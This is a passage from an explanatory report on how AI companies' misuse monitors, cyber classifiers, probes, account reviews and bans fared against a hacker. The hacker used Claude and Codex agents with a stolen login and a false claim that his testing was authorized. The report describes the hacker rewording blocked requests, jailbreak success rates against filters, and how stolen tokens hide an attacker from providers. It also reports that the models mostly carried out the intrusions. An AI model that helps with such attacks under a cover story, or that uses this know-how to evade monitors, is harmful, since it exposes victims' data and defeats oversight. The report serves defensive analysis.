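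Pramod and colleagues also asked whether the alarm came at the right time. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In one of their examples, those points were message 25, when an agent committed to sending a phishing email it had drafted earlier, and message 68, when it mailed the stolen passwords to the attacker. The monitors that judged the agent's actions raised timely alarms in only 33% to 50% of the harmful transcripts. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

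Early alarms would be a serious problem in security work because the preparatory steps are scanning and looking up known flaws, which every tester does. In this case, though, the safeguards acted too late, and most of the ten stops came after the hacker had taken the data. The monitors reacted to alarming subject matter as well as to what the agent did. Most of them still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The exact numbers may not be reliable because one AI model wrote all the transcripts.

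In all these studies, the finished project is plainly harmful once someone puts the pieces together. No client would hire a security tester to build a phishing kit aimed at a named stranger, for example. A monitor that put the hacker's pieces together would have found a complete intrusion into a company, which a red team exercise also produces. The studies' methods would still have helped with the evidence that distinguishes an attack from an exercise, such as the ranking of victims and the borrowed servers, but a monitor would have to look for that evidence specifically.

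These results also come from monitors that researchers built or could download. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) notes that there were no public evaluations of the monitoring systems that Anthropic and other large AI companies run.

### Summaries for human reviewers

Anthropic has described a system it developed for computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate ordinary programs. One of the company's worries was click fraud. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm that cheats advertisers, and only the pattern of use shows which.

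*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system first uses a model to summarize what the user wanted in each interaction and what happened in the real world. An interaction can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the summary is a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its conclusion. The instructions describe known kinds of abuse but also cover anything else that looks clearly harmful. This allowed the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not listed. Human reviewers start with the report. If it looks serious, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others,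 and can then warn or ban the user.

Anthropic's staff checked summaries of single interactions against the originals and judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Those figures don't measure the share of abusers caught. Sumers and colleagues say that reviewers found the user-level reports highly reliable, but give no rate of missed abusers or false alarms.

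By August 2025, about six months before the hacker took over the developer's server, Anthropic was also using the method to look for harmful cyber activity (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). The company doesn't say there whether the monitoring included Claude Code.

The method suits this case better than filtering single requests. The summaries record what the user wanted, so many of those about the hacker would probably have included his claim that the testing was authorized. But a report on hundreds of them should also have mentioned the growing list of companies, the copied databases and the sums of money, with references a reviewer could check. The reviewer could then have asked him for a client's name.

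This kind of review takes time, and the theft of a database can't be undone, so the review would probably have come too late for the first companies he broke into. But the campaign went on for months, and even a review that took several weeks could have protected some of the later ones.

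## The automated filters and the models they covered

An automated filter checks each exchange while the agent is working and can stop a command before it reaches the target, whereas human review takes days or weeks. By the end of April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both running filters built to catch hacking, which they had introduced with newer models than the ones the hacker used.

### How a filter works beside the model

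A filter is usually a smaller AI model that runs alongside the main one. It scores how likely the user's request or the model's answer is to fall into a category the company wants to stop. The company sets a threshold, and text that scores above it triggers some action.

The model behind a coding agent writes commands in its answers, and the agent program on the user's machine then runs them. A filter that checks answers can therefore block an attack before it affects the target. It also has more information than a filter that checks only requests, since the hacker often typed just a few words.

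OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage filter that covers prompts, tool calls and outputs. A fast classifier first decides whether the text is about cybersecurity. OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of the text that is. A slower reasoning model then assigns that text to a category in OpenAI's list of cyber risks. The filter acts on "high-risk dual use", such as complex exploits and large-scale scanning, and on "harmful actions", such as stealing data from someone else's system.

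Anthropic also uses classifiers to check both requests and outputs, along with what it calls probes. According to SC Media, these monitor the model's activations while it generates a response. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally to produce each word. A probe looks for patterns in them that tend to accompany harmful answers, so it should depend less on the user's exact wording. That could have helped against the hacker, who reworded whatever the safeguards stopped. But Claude mostly treated his work as legitimate, and it isn't clear that a probe would detect an attack that the model treats as an authorized test.

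A high score can lead to a block, a reroute or a flag. A blocked user gets an error, which can arrive partway through an answer. A rerouted request is answered by a less capable model. A flagged exchange goes ahead, and the company keeps a record for later. The same filter can trigger all three responses. OpenAI uses its monitor to reroute some traffic, track risky behaviour by account, and identify possible advanced attackers for investigation.

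The company's response can also depend on what data it keeps. Under *Cybersecurity checks*, its rules for developers who connect their own software to its models, OpenAI can temporarily suspend a customer's access once suspicious traffic passes a certain level. It also blocks single requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, presumably because it can't study those requests later.

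OpenAI has published results from testing its second-stage monitor on deliberately difficult material, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases that security experts had labelled by hand. The monitor caught 77.8% of the high-risk and harmful user prompts, and 37.1% of its flags on prompts were correct. It caught 88.8% of the high-risk and harmful model responses, but only 24.1% of its flags on responses were correct. OpenAI says it accepted the false alarms to miss less. Ordinary traffic is easier to sort than this test set, so the figures don't show how the monitor performs from day to day.

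OpenAI also paid testers to try to defeat the monitor. In 1,375 hours, they found six universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that got forbidden material past it on all six sample requests, and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed about ten hours to build a jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each. Less skilled teams found no universal jailbreak, which suggests the amateur hacker wouldn't have found one either.

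However, he told a plausible story and asked for things that professionals ask for, rather than using that sort of trick. The better comparison is a second campaign, in which testers looked for requests and answers that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. They reported 279 in 2,151 hours, and expert reviewers confirmed 132.

### Which models had a filter, and when

The hacker's campaign overlapped with the introduction of these filters almost week for week.

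| Date | The hacker | The companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 18, 2025 | | OpenAI publishes its safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex, with no real-time cyber filter described |
| February 2, 2026 | Breaks into the developer's server | |
| February 5 | | OpenAI announces automated cyber monitors with GPT-5.3-Codex |
| By February 6 | | Anthropic adds six cyber probes with Opus 4.6, to track misuse |
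| February 16 | Copies the developer's Claude installation | |
| April | | Anthropic introduces automatic cyber blocks with Opus 4.7 |
| Early June | A server owner finds his files | |
| June 9 | | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with stricter filters |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published three days after the hacker got into the developer's server, describes the "automated classifier-based monitors" as a safeguard for models like GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wasn't certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but couldn't rule it out.

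The hacker's Codex model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell below that line. OpenAI described safety training and an expanding monitoring and enforcement pipeline for it, but nothing that would block or reroute a request as it came in.

OpenAI had run its new filter in blocking mode on GPT-5.2-Codex, the older model the hacker used, before the campaign began, so incompatibility wasn't the reason the released product lacked it. Testers started attacking the filter in December 2025 with GPT-5.2 Thinking behind it, and by January 2026 they were attacking it with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI seems to have left the filter off in the released product because its rules required one only for models rated High. The rule for outside developers still worked this way in November 2026, when the extra automated checks applied to models rated High or Critical.

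The rule makes sense if the worry is how many more hackers a new model would create, but it fits this case badly. In the threat analysis behind the filter, OpenAI distinguished sustained, well-organized campaigns, which the filter targeted, from "conventional cyber abuse", by which it meant opportunistic and fairly simple crime such as phishing and credential harvesting. The hacker searched for unpatched servers and took what he found, which was much closer to conventional abuse, even though he kept it up for months.

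Anthropic's timeline for real-time blocking is less clear. When it launched Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that six new probes would "help us track different forms of potential misuse", and that it might start blocking abuse in real time "in the near future". Fortune (2026) reported on February 6 that the company was expanding its enforcement to include blocking malicious traffic, which sounds as if the change was already under way, but Anthropic's own wording supports only a plan to do so.

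Automatic blocking came with Opus 4.7. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that it was the first model on which Anthropic tested the new safeguards, as practice for a wider release of its more powerful Mythos models. In *Claude Opus 4.7 Drops with Built-In Cyber Safeguards*, the security practitioner jcmunera told colleagues that they might see refusals on requests that had worked under Opus 4.6. This prediction fits Anthropic's description of the change, but it is weak evidence of what users experienced because jcmunera made it on release day.

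OALABS names only Opus 4.5 as the hacker's Claude model. That model lacked the probes announced with Opus 4.6 and, at least when the campaign started, the blocks introduced with Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have extended the blocks to Opus 4.5 in the spring. A company can put a new filter in front of an old model, and Anthropic's mid-2026 help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, refers to Opus and Sonnet models without giving version numbers.

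The ten stops that OALABS counted don't show whether the new blocks applied to an old model. Some of the stops from Claude could have come from those blocks, and a cluster after April would suggest that they did, but the published accounts of the logs don't give the dates.

The hacker probably did most of his work without encountering a filter designed for hacking. The low number of stops is therefore poor evidence of how well those filters work, and better evidence of a gap in coverage. Both companies added their new protections to new models but kept selling the previous generation, which could already do everything he needed.

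### The four categories and the safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a week before OALABS published its findings. A few weeks later, it posted a detailed list of what the model's cyber filters should stop. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) first recorded the post on July 3. The list covers Fable 5 and never applied to the hacker's sessions with Opus 4.5. It is still the most detailed public statement of what either company intends to block, so it helps show which parts of his work a modern filter would target.

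Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories:

- Prohibited use offers attackers far more than it offers defenders, or is openly criminal. It includes ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, and moving stolen data out of its owner's control. The filters should block all of it.
- High-risk dual use is dangerous but also part of a security professional's normal day, such as developing exploits, stealing credentials or moving from one compromised machine to the next. The filters should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit it to people it knows to be legitimate.
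- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence. Scanning publicly accessible systems belongs here, as does finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks "a large fraction".
- Benign use covers secure programming, installing patches, reading logs, studying malware that someone else wrote, and general education. Any block here is probably a mistake.

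The cyber filters don't cover some related activities, including fraud without a hacking element, general financial crime and "wallet stealing". Anthropic says that separate classifiers handle some of these and that it doesn't consider others harmful.

The hacker's activities fall into nearly every part of this scheme.

| What he did | Closest entry in Anthropic's list | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
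| Scanned addresses and domains | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Low-risk dual use |
| Matched services to known flaws | Finding flaws that other tools can find | Low-risk dual use |
| Asked how criminals sell access | Dark web research | Low-risk dual use |
| Wrote and ran exploits | Exploit development and gaining access | High-risk dual use |
| Collected passwords and keys | Credential theft | High-risk dual use |
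| Copied databases to his own machine | Moving stolen data out of the owner's control | Prohibited |
| Launched attacks from hacked servers | Offensive infrastructure, including staging | Prohibited |
| Copied the bitcoin wallet | Wallet stealing | Outside the filters' scope |

Under these rules, a filter that worked as intended would have stopped each intrusion at the exploit, before he had taken anything. The stops in the logs came much later, mostly when he asked about money.

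His cover story would also have been much less useful. A filter can't check authorization any better than the model can, so Anthropic blocks high-risk work on Fable 5 for everyone except professionals it has verified, who can use a version without these blocks. The high-risk list includes "penetration testing" and "red teaming", so a user who insists that he is doing an authorized red team exercise is describing a blocked activity.

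Questions about money, such as how to price a customer database, are not obviously on Anthropic's list of cyber harms. They are closest to general financial crimes, which Anthropic leaves to other safeguards. The Fable 5 filters would therefore be strongest where the hacker met almost no resistance, and would have little to do with the questions about money, which Claude did sometimes resist.

OpenAI also puts "high-scale scanning" in its high-risk category, whereas Anthropic treats scanning public systems as low-risk. The hacker gave Claude whole ranges of internet addresses, so OpenAI's rules might have caught him one step earlier. This difference may not matter much, because a cautious setting can block low-risk work as well.

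Anthropic calls this cautious setting the safety margin. A filter makes mistakes near its boundary, so the company moves the boundary to also block requests it considers probably harmless. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it made the margin for this model much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would block many more innocent requests and annoy users.

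The margin also protects against rewording. A slightly gentler request for something dangerous will often still fall inside the margin and be blocked, and someone who does get past the filter may only get answers to the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic classes the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind. A wide margin would therefore have made the hacker's habit of rewording blocked requests less effective.

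Anthropic can change how much its classifiers block without retraining the main model. After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that it should have left alone, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but conceded that it also flags more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic later updated its biology classifier, and says it will flag many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

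### Why most alarms are false

A filter that classifies nearly every session correctly can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because attackers are rare. The example below shows how this happens, using invented numbers rather than figures from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Suppose an AI company's filter screens 10,000 sessions of security work, of which 20 are malicious. It catches 90% of the malicious sessions, or 18, and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,980 legitimate ones, or about 200. Only about 8% of the roughly 218 flagged sessions are malicious.

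In general, let *p* be the share of sessions that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious sessions the filter catches, and *f* the share of legitimate ones it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is 0.002, *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.02. Because *p* is so small, *f* is the main reason so few flags are right. For half of its flags to be right, a filter that catches 18 attackers could wrongly flag only 18 of the 9,980 legitimate sessions, or about 0.18%.

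The company can move the threshold instead. A strict filter acts on lower scores, so it catches more attackers and more innocent people, and a lenient one does the reverse. With invented but plausible numbers, the trade-off looks like this:

| Setting | Attackers flagged, of 20 | Legitimate sessions flagged, of 9,980 | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 12 | 20 | 32 | 38% |
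| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 2%) | 18 | 200 | 218 | 8% |
| Strict (catches 95%, wrongly flags 10%) | 19 | 998 | 1,017 | 2% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one catches six more attackers and adds 180 false alarms. Moving from the middle to the strict one catches only one more attacker and adds about 800. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the company does with a flag. If an employee spends ten minutes reviewing each one, the middle setting requires about 36 hours of work and the strict one about 170. If each flag automatically blocks the user, no one has to review it, but the strict setting stops almost a thousand people from doing legitimate work.

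The accuracy of the flags depends as much on the share of sessions that are malicious as on the quality of the filter. If 200 of the 10,000 sessions were malicious instead of 20, the same filter at its middle setting would raise about 376 flags, and 48% of them would be right. This is one good reason for OpenAI's two-stage design, in which the first stage sorts out ordinary programming and leaves the second with fewer sessions, a larger share of which are attacks.

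In the example, a flag was right if the user was an attacker, but OpenAI's test counted a flag as correct if the text was high-risk or harmful, whoever had written it. Flagging an honest penetration tester who was developing an exploit would have counted as correct. Even the correct quarter or third of OpenAI's flags on hard cases would therefore include people authorized to do the work. OpenAI lists the result among its remaining risks, as a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem in which false alarms accumulate and delay the discovery of real attackers.

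### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

Rerouting flagged requests makes all these false alarms easier to tolerate. On Fable 5, a request that trips the cyber filter goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user gets a notice. The Hacker News (2026) reports the same arrangement for flagged requests in biology and chemistry. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's guide that cites OpenAI's documentation, gives GPT-5.2 as the fallback in Codex, as does ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026).

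When the filter reroutes requests to a weaker model, a programmer flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the company can set a stricter threshold. An attacker whom the filter catches loses any ability that only the strongest model has. If only Fable 5 could find a particular flaw, for example, rerouting would prevent the attacker from using it to find that flaw.

The filter on Fable 5 sends exploit requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, so it can't prevent a crime that Opus 4.8 is able to carry out. Opus 4.5, an earlier model in the same series, was enough for the hacker's break-ins. If he had been using Fable 5, his exploit requests would have gone to a model that was probably better at the job than the one he used.

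Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. While investigating the Amazon bypass, it checked whether other models could write the one exploit demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. All eight models it tested could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic fairly cited this as evidence that the bypass had exposed nothing special. The result also means that, for a flaw of this kind, losing access to the strongest model hinders an attacker very little.

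OpenAI's fallback, GPT-5.2, is even closer to the model the hacker used, since it is the general-purpose counterpart of GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI published results for three models on the same eleven scenarios, which it ran on simulated company networks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten, GPT-5.2-Codex eight and GPT-5.2 Thinking seven. The seven that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved included breaking into a vulnerable web application and stealing valid credentials, which is roughly the level of this campaign.

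Irregular, a security company that tested the models for OpenAI, found no clear drop in hacking ability from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 100% of Irregular's simulated network attacks, compared with 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is better. But these results make it hard to argue that rerouting users to GPT-5.2 deprives them of a capable hacking tool.

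Whether a rerouted request gets an answer therefore depends on the safeguards around the second model. Anthropic's help page says that Opus models block exploitation and mass data theft by default. A request for an exploit that was blocked on Fable 5 should therefore meet another filter on Opus 4.8, while a harmless request caught by Fable 5's broad filter has a good chance of being answered. GPT-5.2 came out before OpenAI rated any model High for cybersecurity, and the company's published rules don't require such a filter for it. An attacker using GPT-5.2 would mainly face the model's own refusals, which depend on how convincing the user's story is.

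## Stolen accounts, monitoring and bans

Anthropic and OpenAI can ban a customer whose requests have got past both the model and the filters, but they first have to review the account's activity over days or months and decide that its user is an attacker. The hacker was hard to catch this way, whether or not he planned it, because the Claude account he used seems to have belonged to somebody else.

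### From sign-up to ban

Enforcement begins at sign-up, when a new customer normally gives an email address and a way to pay, and the provider turns away people in countries it doesn't serve. Anthropic also has an identity check, separate from its vetting of security professionals who want looser safeguards. According to Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's help text, the user submits an identity document and a selfie to an outside company, Persona. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can consult them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

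The provider can see which internet addresses the account's requests come from, when they arrive and how much computing they use. It can also read their text, unless it has agreed not to keep it. If the filters flag enough requests, or a single serious one, an investigator may read more of the account's activity and decide what to do.

Anthropic gets leads from its own detection systems and from user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Outside researchers also supply some. According to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company found a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary organization.

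Anthropic (2025) lists warnings, suspension and termination of access as penalties. The company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. In the second half, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. These totals cover violations of every kind, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so they are almost useless for judging how well the company catches hackers.

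OpenAI has a broadly similar system of automated monitors, account-level tracking and suspensions. Both companies have good reason to keep the exact thresholds secret, since an attacker who knew them could stay just below them.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on which hackers Anthropic catches. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

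Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, which usually happens before an attack begins. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to others inside a network. Four-fifths had misused Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. They added these components because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one of them was zero. They wanted the score to pick up cases such as a novice who produces a working exploit while experimenting, with no wish to hurt anyone.

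That choice matters because even if a reviewer believed the hacker's claim of authorized testing, making his threat profile look mild, the account would still score on the other two components. An honest penetration tester's account would score on them too, so an investigator alerted by the score still has to find out whether there is a client.

The hackers whose accounts received the highest risk scores used Claude for hands-on work inside networks they had already broken into, such as collecting passwords. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its score. The state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The amateur's sessions were full of hands-on work, so his account would probably have scored well above average if anyone had scored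 it.

Nobody knows how many malicious accounts Anthropic missed, so the study can't be used to calculate a detection rate, the share of malicious accounts that were caught. The 832 accounts caught would be 83% of the total if there were 1,000 malicious accounts that year, but less than 1% if there were 100,000.

Even the number of accounts caught is unknown, since the 832 are only a subset of those that Anthropic investigated and banned. The team chose accounts for which it had enough detail to identify the techniques used. This may have over-represented Claude Code users, whose sessions leave a fuller record than short chats. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, but Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise.

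The study period also includes the first weeks of the amateur's campaign, so one of the accounts he used could be among the 832. The published data are anonymous and don't show whether it is.

### A paying customer with a clean history

According to OALABS, the copied Claude installation contained files dating back to months before the break-in, and the session logs indicated that both men were using the same instance.

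A copied installation can include a working login. On Linux, Claude Code keeps its login details in an unencrypted file, according to cyborghound, a blogger who investigated the hijacking of their own account. The file contains an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends to prove which account it is using, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Anyone who copies the file can use the account from another machine without a password. Most rented servers run Linux, so the files that the hacker copied on February 16 probably included the developer's login.

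Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published what it saw of the accounts the hacker used. The table below is therefore an inference from how such services work, and assumes the copied Claude kept using the developer's account.

| Signal | What Anthropic would probably have seen | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | The developer's usual payments | None needed |
| History | Months of website design and other ordinary work | None needed |
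| Login | No new login, because the copy already had one | None needed |
| Location | Requests from a server at Vultr as well as one at Hetzner | The developer had rented a second server |
| Volume | Heavier use, perhaps from two places at once | A bigger project, or several agents at work |
| Subject | Website work mixed with scanning, exploits and copied databases | The developer had taken up security testing |

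The first three signals would have made the account look more trustworthy than one the hacker had opened himself. A new account used for attacks from its first day has no other history, whereas this one belonged to a paying customer and had a long record of harmless work, some of which may have continued during the break-ins. A reviewer would have seen two people's work under one identity and had good reason to think one person had done it all.

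An identity check by Anthropic wouldn't have helped much, because the developer, who wasn't doing the hacking, could have passed it with a genuine passport and a matching selfie. The help text on Diffchecker dates from April and June, and by then the hacker had been using the copy for about two months.

The last three rows of the table could have raised suspicion, particularly in combination. If an account is first used from a new hosting company and first used for hacking within the same two weeks, it may have been stolen. A provider can check this more easily than whether a penetration test is authorized, because it doesn't need to know anything about the target. It can sign the account out everywhere and ask for a new login. The real owner can log in again, but a thief who has only the copied file can't. If the account wasn't stolen, the customer loses only a minute or two.

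A ban would have been a much worse remedy. It would have locked an innocent developer out of his account and might barely have slowed the hacker, who kept archives of other stolen installations. If the logins in them still worked, he could have quickly replaced a banned account by unpacking another archive.

The developer would also have had trouble noticing. Once the hacker was working from his own copy, his new session logs wouldn't have appeared among the developer's files. The developer might have seen a usage limit run out early or a larger bill, but a busy programmer can easily put that down to his own work.

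The evidence about the developer's account covers only Claude. The hacker may have used Codex through another stolen account or one he had opened himself.

### Stolen access in other campaigns

Many other criminals were stealing access to AI models in the same months. Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several, the attackers used session tokens, like the developer's, or API keys, the long codes a customer's software sends to identify the account to bill.

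The report says a thief can sell such credentials ("loot"), run his attacks at the owner's expense ("compute"), and have the provider attribute his activity to the owner ("cover"). Cover may have mattered most to the amateur. A Claude subscription costs far less than a company's stolen customer database might fetch, but a subscription in his own name would have given Anthropic a payment record leading to him.

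The report's clearest example of an attacker using stolen accounts to hide activity is a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for keys their owners had left inside and checked which ones still worked. A second program spread the requests across the working keys, so that each owner's account carried a little extra traffic mixed in with its normal use.

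This hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic tracked as targets. The amateur in the OALABS case, who also breached 14, is a different person and was after money. The hacktivist wanted to expose a political movement's supporters, and built a search engine where anyone could look them up by name.

Anthropic caught the hacktivist, so stolen keys don't hide an attacker forever. But the hacktivist's system made detection harder than the amateur's did, because it spread requests over many keys and so left less unusual activity in any one account. The amateur's copied installation put a lot of unusual work into a single account.

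Other attackers picked up AI keys during ordinary break-ins. Anthropic says suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then switched to those keys and kept attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. The same person later attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, trying but failing to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

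Anthropic stresses that the criminals in these cases stole the keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems. The distinction is fair, but a provider still depends on the security of every customer and every tool those customers connect. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that a breach at OpenCode, another coding agent, may have exposed its users' keys for all three companies at once.

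Thieves can also disguise where they are working from. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes attackers who use stolen session tokens through proxy networks, which hide the source of the traffic, and "anti-detect" browsers, which are built to make one machine look like another. The amateur seems to have relied only on rented and hacked servers to hide his home IP address.

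Bans work poorly against anyone with spare accounts. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train its own models on. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to a second set. The amateur had far fewer spare accounts, but even a handful could have been enough to get around bans for a while.

A provider can respond by looking for what the accounts have in common. Anthropic, quoted in PC Gamer, said it traced thousands of fraudulent accounts using "infrastructure indicators" and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies in the industry. One such indicator would be several unrelated customers starting to work from the same rented server. The amateur would have produced it if he ran more than one of his stolen installations on the same machine.

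### Hijacked sessions and forced sign-outs

In late August 2026, Anthropic showed that it could find at least some stolen logins when it signed a number of Claude users out and emailed them an explanation. That email is the primary source on the episode, and a recipient made it public on Reddit. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) reproduces a long passage from it.

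In the email, Anthropic told account owners that a "bad actor" was using infostealers, malware that copies passwords and login data from a computer, to steal Claude sessions and use up what the owners had paid for. "Our systems detected this activity on your account," Anthropic wrote. It had ended the stolen sessions and removed the saved payment cards, and it refunded charges it identified as unauthorized.

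Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* explains why two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code, didn't protect these people. Two-factor authentication happens at login, after which the website gives the browser a small file called a session cookie so the user doesn't have to log in again at every click. A thief who copies the cookie looks like someone who has already passed both checks. The token in a copied Claude Code installation works much the same way.

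The email doesn't show that Anthropic could have spotted the amateur in February. It came more than six months later and concerned someone who was using up the allowance on many accounts. One person using many customers' sessions may leave a common trace, such as a shared server, and owners who see their allowance vanish are likely to complain. Both signs are much weaker when one other person uses a single developer's account. The email also doesn't mention what the thief did with Claude, so Anthropic may have recognized the theft without looking at the requests.

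That would be encouraging, because a false claim of authorized testing can't affect a method that ignores the content of requests. If Anthropic had applied the method to the developer's account, the hacker would have lost access no matter how professional his prompts sounded.

Anthropic told its users that signing them out does not remove the malware, which can copy the next login too. In a passage quoted in *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026), the company added that the infection might be old and that the thief had only now begun picking out the Claude sessions. The developer would have faced a similar problem, since the hacker had broken into the server itself. If the hacker still had access when the developer logged in again, he could have copied the new login.

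### Whether either company had noticed

No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI detected the amateur before a server owner found his files in early June. He had been using the developer's Claude since February, so if Anthropic noticed him, it didn't stop him.

A suspension would probably have shown up in the logs, because the agent would have been unable to reach the model. Help Net Security and VPNCentral both describe the stops in the logs, and neither mentions a suspended account. Anthropic may still have cut off some of the accounts the hacker stole, and he may have moved on to others. That would fit with the spare installations he kept, but nothing published so far supports it.

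Anthropic's September report covers the months when the hacker was active, but none of its hacking cases matches his. This is weak evidence that the company missed him, because the report includes only the cases Anthropic considered most notable and novel, and an unskilled man exploiting old flaws might not have qualified.

Anthropic's systems registered the nine policy violations. If all nine were on the developer's account, they averaged about two a month from February to early June. A threshold low enough to catch the hacker on violations alone would also have caught OALABS, which triggered several while studying his logs. OpenAI had even less evidence, with a single violation.

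According to Axios, the other hackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied also used mostly closed models. These run on the provider's own servers, so the provider could in principle have monitored the hackers' activity. Providers may have already identified some of them, but outsiders can't tell because AI companies seldom announce individual bans. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's account records could show whether either company had already identified the amateur.

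## How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have commented publicly on the amateur's campaign. They may have privately banned the accounts he used or warned the companies he breached, but no announcement of either has turned up. Help Net Security reported the findings on June 17, 2026, a day after OALABS published them, and TechRadar followed on June 22. Neither article includes a statement from Anthropic or OpenAI or says that the reporter asked for one. The same is true of BGR's coverage and of *AI agent–driven attack campaign*, a trade press report.

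If Anthropic looked for the account after June 16, it could have used the dates, hosting companies and file names that OALABS published to find the right sessions, if it still had them. Those sessions would have contained the victims' names.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five hacking operations at length, and none of them matches the amateur's. The suspected ShinyHunters members come closest in method, because they also looked for unpatched systems and often left the AI to work out the details. But they put stolen data on a public website to pressure a victim into paying a ransom, and one of them ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic banned their accounts and contacted victims, authorities and other companies. Nobody has said publicly whether the amateur's 14 victims were also contacted.

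### What Anthropic promised after two earlier cases

Anthropic had already responded publicly to two campaigns in which attackers posed as security testers. The first was the extortion campaign it described in August 2025. Anthropic reported that Claude Code had scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways employees use to reach a company's network from outside. Anthropic banned the attacker's accounts. It also said it had built a classifier for this kind of activity and added a new detection method, so it would find similar cases sooner.

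The second was the Chinese espionage campaign, which Anthropic made public in November 2025. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, the company said Claude had done 80–90% of the work. It also said it had quickly shut down accounts, notified the affected organizations and shared intelligence with the authorities. Anthropic then announced that it had expanded its detection and improved the classifiers that flag malicious activity.

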